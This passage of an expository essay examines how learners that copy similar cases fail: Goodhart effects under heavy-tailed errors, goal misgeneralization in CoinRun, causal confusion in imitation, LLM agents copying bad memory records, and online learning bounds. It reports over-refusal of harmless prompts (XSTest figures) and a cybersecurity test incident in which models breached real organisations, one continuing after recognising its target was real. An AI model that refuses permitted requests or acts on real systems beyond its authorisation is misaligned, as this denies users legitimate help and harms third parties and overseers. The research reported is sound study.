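The example is extreme because all the cases have the same true distance. Suppose instead that the true distances are normally distributed around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that half of the variation in measured distance is real. The case that measures nearest out of 100 then has an average measured distance of 0.29 and an average true distance of 0.65. Out of 1,000, the averages are 0.08 and 0.54. In this model, the share of the improvement in measured distance that is real stays fixed at the squared correlation between measured and true distance. *Photons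 = Tokens* concludes that only better proxies help and stronger optimisation does not, but its own formula implies that choosing from more cases does find closer ones. The danger is in trusting their measured distances, which make them look closer than they are.

A second, independent measurement of the chosen case exposes the problem, because on average it equals the true distance. Mason, Tripathy and Nowak (2021), in *Nearest Neighbor Search Under Uncertainty*, study how many repeated measurements it takes to find the true nearest neighbour. With naive averaging, the number grows as one over the square of the gap between the distances to the nearest and second-nearest cases. With errors of 0.2, a gap of 0.1 requires at least about 4 measurements per case, and a gap of 0.01 requires about 400. The clinic cannot know the gap in advance because it depends on the distances the clinic is trying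 to estimate. The paper's algorithm therefore keeps measuring only the cases that could still be nearest.

Repetition works only if the errors are independent. Measuring the two 3.0 mm spots again and again will not reveal a difference in texture.

The previous section noted that a learner could include every feature, but would then have to store many more cases. Including every feature also makes similarity less reliable when the features are noisy. *The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the chance that the truly nearer of two cases still looks nearer once every feature carries noise. Suppose one stored case is identical to the new one, another differs from it by 1 in each of ten features, and normal noise with standard deviation 1 is then added to every feature of all three cases. With 100 features in total, the formula gives the identical case a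 61% chance of looking nearer. With 10,000 features, the chance falls to 51%.

Adding features is not always harmful, though. If the second case differed by 1 in *every* feature, 100 features would raise the chance to 99%. The outcome depends on whether the true gap between the squared distances grows faster than the square root of the number of features. Vandaele and colleagues show that neighbours can still be the right ones when all distances come out nearly equal, as tends to happen with many features, even if most of each distance is noise. Researchers have often treated such distances as meaningless. Texture is therefore worth adding if it matters, though a hundred irrelevant measurements may obscure it.

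### How the tails of the error change the result

All of this assumed normally distributed errors, where very large errors are extremely rare. Other distributions produce very large errors much more often, and selection can then go badly wrong.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. In one of its settings, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1, which suits similarity well because true closeness also has an upper limit. If the goal is true closeness and the error has a standard deviation of 0.2, their sum is a similarity score that can exceed 1. The table gives the average true closeness of cases that score above a given threshold. Cases picked at random would average 0.5.

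| Type of error | Score above 1.2 | Score above 2 | Score above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Exponential | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Power law (density falling as x^(−3.5)) | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

When the similarity measure's errors are normally distributed, stricter selection keeps finding closer cases. With exponential errors, stricter selection stops helping but does no harm, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, the top matches score high mostly because of error, and past a certain point a higher score means a worse match, which they call a strong Goodhart's law. In the limit, the rule does no better than copying a stored case at random.

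They also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have correlation ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.9, this threshold is about 48%. Copying the nearest of 100 cases means selecting the top 1%, which would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, conditioning on ever higher scores brings the expected goal back to its unselected average. If instead the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit. "Catastrophic" here means that selection ends up achieving nothing, which is as bad as copying a random patient's treatment. Their tests on two reward models, which score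 the answers of language models, mostly suggested light tails, but this is weak evidence about distances, which are a different kind of score.

The weak point of these results, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Omitting a feature violates that assumption. A measure that ignores texture is wrong about exactly the pairs that differ in texture, where copying does the most harm. In one example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the error tends to be large when the goal is low, and selection drives the expected goal towards its minimum. Surprisingly, a lighter tail makes this worse. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 4 when the tail parameter is 3, and by 16 when it is 5 and the tail is lighter. So a clinic that has checked its errors for extreme values still needs to check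 which pairs the errors affect.

### Whether these are Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition requires that optimisation *cause* the breakdown. One way to test this is to let the rule choose from more cases while holding everything else fixed. If selection is the cause, the breakdown should appear or get worse as the number of cases increases.

| Failure | Effect of choosing the nearest from more cases | Goodhart effect in the strict sense? |
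|---|---|---|
| Noisy distances | the nearest looks closer than it is, by more and more | yes |
| Omitted texture, unrelated to size | none | no |
| Cliff at 3 mm | fewer errors | no |
| Texture given too little weight | none at first, then fewer errors | no |
| Irregular 3.0 mm spot at the second hospital | more errors | doubtful |

An omitted feature can cause errors without any optimisation, as the clinic with a single stored case showed. If half of the stored cases are irregular whatever their size, the nearest of 1,000 is as likely to have the wrong texture as one drawn at random. Near a cliff, however, selecting from more cases reduces errors. With a stored case every millimetre, the rule can go wrong up to 0.5 mm from the cliff, but with one every tenth of a millimetre, it can go wrong only up to 0.05 mm away.

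In the doubtful case, suppose the second hospital inherits 50 small smooth cases and 50 large irregular ones. For the new irregular 3.0 mm spot, copying a random case is wrong half of the time and loses 0.25 on average, while copying the nearest is wrong every time and loses 0.5. Selection doubles the loss, but on a strict reading this only resembles Goodhart's law. The patient's arrival reversed the relationship between distance and loss, so the nearby cases were already misleading before the rule selected anything.

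A rule can also meet the definition without doing harm. In the extremal example above, the link between size gap and loss disappears among the closest pairs *because* the rule selects them, which meets the definition, yet the patient may be better off than with a random case. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a pure form of this "benign" Goodhart, in which the correlation vanishes while the goal still goes to its maximum. The software that rescales every spot and the supplier who sorts through the crate are clearer cases, since in both somebody's action makes the measure useless.

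Many authors use the label more loosely. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it when fixed benchmarks fail to show how a model will perform after the distribution shifts, a use that would cover the second hospital. Maier and colleagues also apply it to the gap between what developers intend and what a model learns from a finite sample, though they expect the collapse itself only under strong optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang include overfitting. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that people have stretched the law "perhaps to the point where it is ambiguous what the term means".

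The one good argument for the looser use of the term is that training is also optimisation. If a training procedure tried thousands of distance measures and kept the one that did best on the first clinic's records, it may have dropped texture because size was enough there. Optimisation would then have caused the omission, even though the rule needs no further optimisation to go wrong afterwards. If a person had instead decided to compare spots with a ruler, the rule would make the same mistakes but have no claim to the term, because optimisation would not have caused the omission.

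Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* also starts from omitted features, but it defines proxy failure through maximisation, where someone keeps increasing the proxy and true value eventually falls. In its model, features compete for limited resources, so maximising a proxy drives every feature it leaves out to the lowest possible level. If people start with 3 units of happiness and 3 of beauty, and then maximise happiness alone, they end up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. At the clinic, picking the stored case with the closest size leaves the new patient's spot exactly as irregular as it was before. The harm there comes from ignorance of the spot's texture, not from trading texture away for size.

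The strict use seems better for similarity measures because it separates failures that need different treatment. When selection causes the failure, the clinic can measure the chosen case again, or raise its estimate of the distance to allow for how many cases it searched. Neither step helps when the measure omits a relevant feature. More precise measurements of the two 3.0 mm spots would only confirm that the distance between them is zero, and the rule would still not prompt a question. Somebody has to notice that texture matters and add it to the measure.

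## What trained systems show

The clinic's rule had an explicit distance measure, so anyone could see that it ignored texture. Most trained neural networks have nothing so easy to inspect. Researchers infer which contexts a network treats as alike by changing the context and checking whether the network's action changes. If a network repeats an action in a context where it is wrong, the cause may be its implicit measure of similarity, a wrongly learned goal, or training data that never contained the difference that matters. The experiments in this section vary in how well they distinguish these explanations.

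### The CoinRun agents

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

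The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new context but uses them to pursue something other than the reward.

*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random placement, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. As Langosco and colleagues had pointed out, even a policy that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. The 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it made no effort to reach coins and kept moving to the right after passing them.

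More training on the same kind of levels would not have helped, because "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in all 100,000 of them. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper by another group, found that spreading coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. Variety helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese around within a region in the upper right corner during training, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese.

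It is harder to tell whether the error comes from the agent's goal or from its measure of similarity. An agent that copied what had worked on similar terrain, and ignored the coin when judging similarity, would also dodge obstacles and run to the right. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that counts a path as goal-directed if an agent pursuing some goal is more likely to produce it than a device following an arbitrary fixed rule. On a simple grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that went straight to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to paths that mostly wandered at random. But the researchers had generated these paths specifically for the test, and they say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, "wrong goal" describes the behaviour well, but nobody has measured a goal inside the network.

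The researchers' measurements inside the agent complicate both explanations. The agent has an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then replaced the end wall with one the character could walk through. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor continued through the wall all 114 times the character reached it. The same training had produced something like "reach the wall" in the critic and "go right" in the actor, so it would be a mistake to look for a single measure of similarity behind everything the agent does.

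Two of the other tests are easier to diagnose. In one, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so in effect its measure of similarity gave colour more weight than shape. The small children that Medin and colleagues describe would probably have chosen by shape if the experimenter had given the line a name. The training reward didn't distinguish colour from shape, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines.

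In the other test, the agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed that ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. A wrongly learned goal explains this better than a similarity error does, because the agent could tell keys from chests but overvalued keys. The agent did make one mistake that looks like a pure similarity error. A corner of the screen displays the keys the agent already holds, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect them.

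### Training on levels where the proxy fails

If training needs variety, the designer has to find levels that provide it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursued the proxy goal there could do badly on the true goal. For a mouse that should look for cheese but has learned to go to the corner, a level is usually distinguishing if the cheese is elsewhere, but not if it is in the corner.

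Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average return over the training levels. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1, that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, and that training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in 99% of levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best and training may stop. If every level after training is distinguishing, the same mouse could lose nearly all of the possible return. The paper's first theorem generalises this example. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall, some policy that training could accept will pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment and do badly by the true goal. The theorem shows only that training *could* produce such a policy. Whether it does depends on inductive biases,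 which the theorem does not cover.

The proposed remedy is to minimise worst-case regret, measured against the best policy for each level. An adversary picks the mix of levels on which the current policy has the highest regret, and the agent trains on that mix. The adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse only levels where going to the corner fails. By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable value is also within ε of the best return on *any* mix of the available levels. This follows because the theorem assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so in principle some policy has zero regret on every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.

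Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze tasks they designed, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training became robust only at about 10% in two of the tasks and at about 1% in the third. In the task with the cheese in the corner, every adversarial method they tried was already robust at 1%. Training against the strongest adversary, which could edit levels and knew the best possible return in each, was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested.

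That adversary relied on a separate algorithm that solved each maze to find the best possible return, and designers usually lack such an algorithm. Without one, the adversary has to estimate regret, for example from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. In the keys-and-chests task, an agent seldom gets a high return by chance when chests are rare, so this estimate was poor where it was most needed. The adversary that edits levels was maximising this poor proxy for regret, and it did worse than ordinary training.

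These experiments support the training-data explanation well, at least for mazes. The same network architecture learned the right rule when training contained enough levels in which the right and wrong rules differ. But the method assumes that such levels are available before deployment and that the reward is reliable in them. When the training levels included none of these, the adversary could create them only if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner. If such edits are impossible, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that other assumptions may be needed, such as that the agent can ask an expert for help.

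### Imitators that rely on the wrong cue

An imitation learner learns to predict an expert's action in each context from records of what the expert did, without a reward to maximise. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake only when the light is on. With the dashboard hidden, the same network has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives better even though it has less information.

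Ordinary testing misses this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes in five separate stretches of 20 frames each. In each frame, the light is on if the driver was braking in the previous frame. A rule that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it makes 10 errors and is 99% accurate. On the road, a car using this rule starts with the light off, so it doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car never brakes.

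De Haan and colleagues created this situation in five simulated tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In the video game Pong, they printed a symbol for it on the screen. They then compared imitators with and without this cue. All the imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on records they hadn't trained on. When they had to act for themselves, those with the cue either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator with the cue made better predictions but earned less reward.

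For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues turned to driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, where some imitators could see the car's past path. These imitators also predicted the expert better than those without the history, but they covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with spreads of 5.7 and 2.6). De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings. The results fit their account well, but the evidence seems suggestive rather than strong, because the collision counts varied so much and the experiments didn't test which part of the history caused the worse driving.

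Their remedy is to choose the right features. A context with n features has 2ⁿ possible masks, each blanking out a different subset of them. The researchers train a single network to act under every mask. They then either run it under different masks to see which earn the most reward, or ask the expert what to do in the contexts where the network's actions differ most between masks. MountainCar, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, has three features once the previous action is included, which makes eight masks. Pong has 30 after compression, which makes about a billion. That is too many to test separately, so the method estimates one weight for each feature and combines the weights.

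In MountainCar and in Hopper, which involves a one-legged robot, the method found the correct mask and closed most of the gap within tens of trial runs. In all three video games, it greatly improved on the imitator with the extra cue, and in two of them it matched an imitator trained without the cue. The method works less well when each input number combines several features. When the researchers rotated the MountainCar features to mix them in this way, the score after 30 trial runs fell from −137 to −145.

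Later work narrowed the problem or reduced what the remedy requires. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the 2019 tests used simplified environments with a misleading cue added on purpose. Its method addresses the most common such cue, the learner's previous action, and needs no trial runs in the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) mask misleading features without asking the expert or using rewards, as long as the experimenter can set the starting state. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never masks a feature the expert uses. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

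The imitator's measure of similarity is clearly part of the problem, because masking one feature largely repairs its behaviour. This learner has to drop the previous action, whereas the clinic had to add texture. The cue does harm only when the learner takes over from the expert, because the learner's own actions then determine whether the light is on, and they don't depend on the road in the way the expert's did. This is close to the causal variant of Goodhart's law, in which acting on a proxy breaks the relationship that made it useful. Lack of data is at best a partial explanation, since extra demonstrations closed the gap in some tasks but not in others.

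### Images that are close but need different labels

Researchers in image recognition often specify a distance measure and train a network to give the same answer for every image within some distance of a training image. This is one defence against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network change its answer. The usual measures are the number of pixels that differ and the largest change to any one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

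In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the opposite error by altering images slightly so that the right answer changed, then checking whether the network still gave the old one. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5.

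Their program took a digit, found the closest image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and copied as little of the difference as it could into the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and original images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Kind of alteration | Success in changing the label people give |
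|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.3 | 21% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4 | 37% |
| Any pixels, by up to 0.4, made by hand | 88% |

The researchers then showed networks the images on which people had changed their minds. For images with a few altered pixels, a network with no defence agreed with people's new label 80% of the time, and networks with defences agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. For images with changes of up to 0.4 spread over the whole image, the undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, and one of the best defended networks agreed 8% of the time.

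Another defence came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test images, its network would keep the right answer under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the *original* label 96% of the time, as its designers intended. Its labels matched people's on about 60% of these images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change of this size alters what the digit is.

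This is the clearest case in which the similarity measure itself is at fault, and the local generalization inequality shows how. If a right label scores 1 and a wrong one 0, L has to be at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3, because some labels change within a distance of 0.3. The inequality then allows any loss between images 0.3 or more apart. The defence nevertheless kept the same label out to a distance of 0.4. A smaller radius would have avoided the worst of this but not all of it, since networks that the researchers trained to resist changes below 0.1 were still more vulnerable to these altered images than an undefended network.

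Tramèr and colleagues argue that no radius works because pixel distance doesn't reliably reflect changes in what an image shows. They made two altered copies of a goldfinch photograph, each the same pixel distance from the original. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise but looks unchanged. A network that ignores all changes of this size will label the pineapple a goldfinch, and one that reacts to all of them will mislabel the noisy photograph.

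They call a distance aligned with the task if every image is closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. They also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the task perfectly. Alignment demands far more than local generalization does, so a rule that relies on similarity can work without it. With an aligned distance, one stored example of each digit would be enough to label every other image. If three cases lie on a line, with label A at 0 and 5 and label B at 6, the distance isn't aligned, because the A at 5 is closer to B than to the other A. Local generalization still holds with L = 1, but the learner has to store more examples or ask more often.

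The training data also contributed. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite number of them wouldn't include their altered digits. So a network can rely on a crude cue, such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST but probably not in general. When the researchers also shifted and rotated the training images, the defended networks agreed with people more often, but still less often than an undefended network did.

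### Language models that copy from memory

An agent built on a language model often stores records of past tasks and what it did. For each new task, a program retrieves the most similar records and shows them to the model as examples. This is close to the nearest-neighbour rule, except that the model writes its own answer instead of returning the stored one unchanged, as a cache does.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that retrieve stored examples of past tasks. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, another plans the path of a self-driving car, and the third identifies attacks on networks of connected devices. The hospital agent turns each question into a list of numbers, or vector, and retrieves the four past questions whose vectors point in the most similar directions. The more similar the retrieved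 task was to the new one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored output, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

A correlation like this could arise without copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. To test this, the researchers retrieved the same records for the driving agent but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Performance rose immediately under every rule for adding records, so the stored answers influence what the agent does.

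The main experiment compared four rules for adding to the agent's memory: add nothing, add every completed task, add only tasks that a language model judged to be good, or add only tasks whose result matched the known right answer. The last rule stands in for a strict human checker. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent got right under each rule.

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
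|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| What a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| What a strict checker approves | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two of the agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing, although storing everything gave them by far the most experience. As the memory grew, the retrieved records became more similar to the new tasks, but many contained mistakes, which the agents copied and then stored as new records. A related problem arose in the last section's noisy clinic, where a fuller store made the nearest case look better whether or not it was safe to copy.

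The errors in this part of the results come mainly from wrong stored answers, not from the similarity measure, and the retrieved tasks may really have been similar. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. They distinguish it from misaligned experience replay, a similarity problem in which some records look close to a new task but don't lead to a similar output when the agent sees them. When the researchers removed records that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average, accuracy with the strict checker rose from 38.9% to 42.7% for hospital records, from 50.9% to 51.8% for driving and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks.

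A rough comparison suggests that bad answers were the larger problem for two of the three agents, and that misleading resemblance was at least as important for the third. Storing only what the strict checker approved, instead of everything, added about 26, 18 and 3 points for the three agents. Removing unhelpful records then added about 4, 1 and 4. The comparison is rough because a record can be unhelpful for reasons other than misleading resemblance. The agents' outputs also differed from the unhelpful records, so the harm may have come less from copying the wrong action than from having no useful example to copy.

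Removing records also requires a good judge of results. When a language model did the judging, removal cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the judge threw out useful records. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, but the researchers also saw experience-following with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages don't reliably show how much a current model would copy.

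### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Language models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes also refuse safe ones that resemble them. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program, for example, shares a verb with requests for help with violence. *XSTest* (2023) measured this with 250 safe prompts of ten types, including figurative language. It distinguished full refusals, which give no help, from partial refusals, which mix some help with a refusal.

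| Model in 2023 | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, first version tested | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, second version tested | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral with a safety instruction | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral without the instruction | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A model can wrongly refuse harmless requests even if its similarity measure is good. Suppose it has the mushroom trainee's payoffs, where helping scores 1 if the request is harmless and 0 if it is harmful, and refusing scores 0.6 either way. The model should then refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 40%. If refusing scores 0.95, because developers consider it much less bad than helping someone do harm, the model should refuse whenever the chance is above 5%, and most of the requests it refuses may be harmless. The two Mistral results fit this explanation. Adding a safety instruction raised full refusals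 from 2 prompts to 24, probably by making the model more cautious, since an instruction doesn't retrain it to compare requests differently.

But caution alone doesn't explain which requests a model refuses. With the safety instruction, Mistral's refusals came mostly from a few types of prompt, and GPT-4's were also concentrated in certain types. So these models seem to have treated particular kinds of safe request as similar to harmful ones. To show that the wording caused a refusal, a tester would need to replace the suspicious word without changing the meaning and see whether the model still refused.

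Newer tests make this easier to investigate. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 12 types and 580 prompts, and labels the words in each prompt that may cause a refusal. It also includes unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score. A companion test uses multi-turn conversations, in which the model must consider the scenario as well as the latest message. Two requests with the same words can need different answers in different conversations, so a model that ignores the earlier turns has the same problem the clinic had with texture.

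A false description of the context can lead to the opposite error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. This happened mostly because the instructions wrongly described the exercise as sealed off, and the models took real systems for part of it. However, one model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

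## Recovery when every mistake is seen

Most of the systems in the last section had finished learning before researchers tested them, so they could repeat the same error indefinitely. An online learner, by contrast, keeps revising its policy. Its recovery is easiest to analyse when it sees the right action after every round. Theory can then bound the number of mistakes it makes before it stops relying on a bad measure of similarity.

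Suppose the clinic now records the size, texture, density and location of each spot. It also has a fixed stock of old cases for which it knows the right action. A similarity measure can count or ignore each of the four features, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible measures. Each measure gives a policy of finding the nearest stored case by that measure and copying its action. After each new patient, the radiologist says whether waiting or a biopsy was right. For now, a right action has a reward of 1 and a wrong one has a reward of 0, so regret is the difference between two counts of mistakes.

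### Halving

Suppose one of the 16 policies is perfect, but the clinic doesn't know which. An obvious method, with which Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, begins, is to follow any candidate that has made no mistakes so far. Each mistake rules out at least the candidate that the clinic was following, so the clinic errs at most 15 times. The Halving algorithm does better by taking a vote:

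1. Ask every surviving candidate what it would do with the new spot.
2. Take the action with more votes. A tie goes to biopsy.
3. When the radiologist reveals the right action, discard every candidate that voted for the other one.

Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the survivors go. The perfect candidate always stays, and the clinic can halve 16 only four times before one candidate is left, so Halving errs at most 4 times. With N candidates, the limit is log₂ N. A possible run looks like this:

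| Spot | Survivors before | Votes for waiting | Votes for biopsy | Right action | Mistake? | Survivors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 6 | biopsy | yes | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | wait | no | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | wait | yes | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | wait | yes | 1 |

Extra candidates raise the maximum number of mistakes very little. With a million candidates, Halving would make at most 19 mistakes. With the billion masks from the Pong experiment by de Haan and colleagues, it would make at most 30, if one of the masks was perfect. Computation is the obstacle there, since each round would need a billion votes.

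However, the limit doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. Suppose that for years every small spot is smooth and every large one is irregular. A measure based only on size and one based only on texture may then agree on every patient, so both remain candidates. The first small, irregular spot splits the candidates, and the majority may well get it wrong. All of a clinic's mistakes might therefore come after years without any.

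### Hedge

Halving fails if no candidate is perfect, because it eventually discards all of them. It discards even a good candidate after one mistake, or after one error by the radiologist. The Hedge algorithm keeps every candidate and gives less weight to those that make more mistakes.

The clinic also has to choose at random, for a reason that Shalev-Shwartz credits to Cover. An adversary who sees the clinic's choice first can always declare the other action right, so the clinic errs in all T rounds. Either "always wait" or "always take a biopsy" is right in at least half of those rounds, so the clinic's regret against the better of the two is at least T/2. Randomising helps if the adversary has to fix the right action before seeing the result of the random choice.

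Hedge works as follows:

1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. For each new spot, pick a candidate at random, with a chance proportional to its weight, and take the action it recommends.
3. When the radiologist reveals the right action, multiply the weight of every candidate that was wrong by e^(−η), and return to step 2.

The learning rate η controls how fast Hedge reacts to mistakes. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the standard choice, η = √(8 ln N / T). For 16 candidates and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.047, so each mistake reduces a candidate's weight by 4.6%. A candidate with 15 more mistakes than another has about half as much weight, and one with 100 more has less than 1% as much.

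With this η, Hedge's expected number of mistakes, M, exceeds the best candidate's number, M*, by at most √(T ln N / 2), which here is about 118. The proof tracks the total weight W.

1. At the end, W is at least e^(−ηM*), because the best candidate alone has that much weight.
2. If the wrong candidates hold a share q of the weight in some round, Hedge errs in that round with probability q. The update multiplies W by 1 − q(1 − e^(−η)), which is at most e^(−ηq + η²/8) by a standard inequality.
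3. W starts at N. Over all T rounds the values of q add up to M, so W ends at no more than N · e^(−ηM + η²T/8).
4. Comparing lines 1 and 3 and taking logarithms gives M − M* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is large when η is small, because Hedge is slow to shift weight away from bad candidates, and the second is large when η is large, because Hedge shifts too much weight in response to chance losses. The standard choice of η makes the two terms equal, at about 59 each.

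If the best candidate errs 600 times in 10,000 rounds, Hedge therefore errs at most 718 times on average. The excess is at most 118 errors, or 0.012 per round, and the per-round limit falls to 0.0012 over a million rounds. With a million candidates instead of 16, the limit on excess errors over 10,000 rounds would rise to only 263.

This way of judging a learner goes back to work such as *How to Use Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, which makes no assumptions about how the sequence arises. The constant in the bound depends on the proof, and a looser argument in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) doubles the bound to about 235. But no algorithm can improve on the √(T ln N) growth rate in the worst case, as *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) points out.

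Hedge does much better when a perfect candidate exists. Shalev-Shwartz shows that with η = 1/2 it then makes at most 4 ln N mistakes on average, or about 11 for 16 candidates. Halving's limit is lower, at 4, but unlike Halving, Hedge would not eliminate the best candidate after a single error by the radiologist.

All of this assumes that the radiologist checks every spot. Versions of Hedge that incur a penalty for each answer matter later, when some mistakes are irreversible.

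### Infinitely many candidates

A realistic distance gives each feature a weight, which can be any number, instead of just counting or ignoring the feature. The clinic therefore has infinitely many candidates to choose from. Both log₂ N and ln N are then infinite, but the clinic may still be able to learn.

The Littlestone dimension does settle it, at least in the worst case. It is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force in a game where, each round, the adversary shows a context, the learner picks one of two actions, and the adversary declares the other one right. At least one policy in the class must agree with all of the adversary's answers. Formally, the dimension is the depth of the deepest binary tree of contexts in which every path of answers agrees with some policy in the class.

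A learner can also guarantee that it makes no more than that number of mistakes. The Standard Optimal Algorithm, which Shalev-Shwartz describes, works like Halving but compares the two groups of survivors differently. For each action, it works out how many more mistakes the adversary could force if that action were right, and picks the action with the higher number. If that action is wrong, the number of mistakes the adversary can still force falls by at least one.

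For N candidate policies, the Littlestone dimension is at most log₂ N, and it can be far smaller. For example, if each policy recommends a biopsy for one exact size and waiting for every other, a learner can recommend waiting until its first mistake. That mistake reveals the size, and the learner never errs again, so the Littlestone dimension is 1 however many sizes there are.

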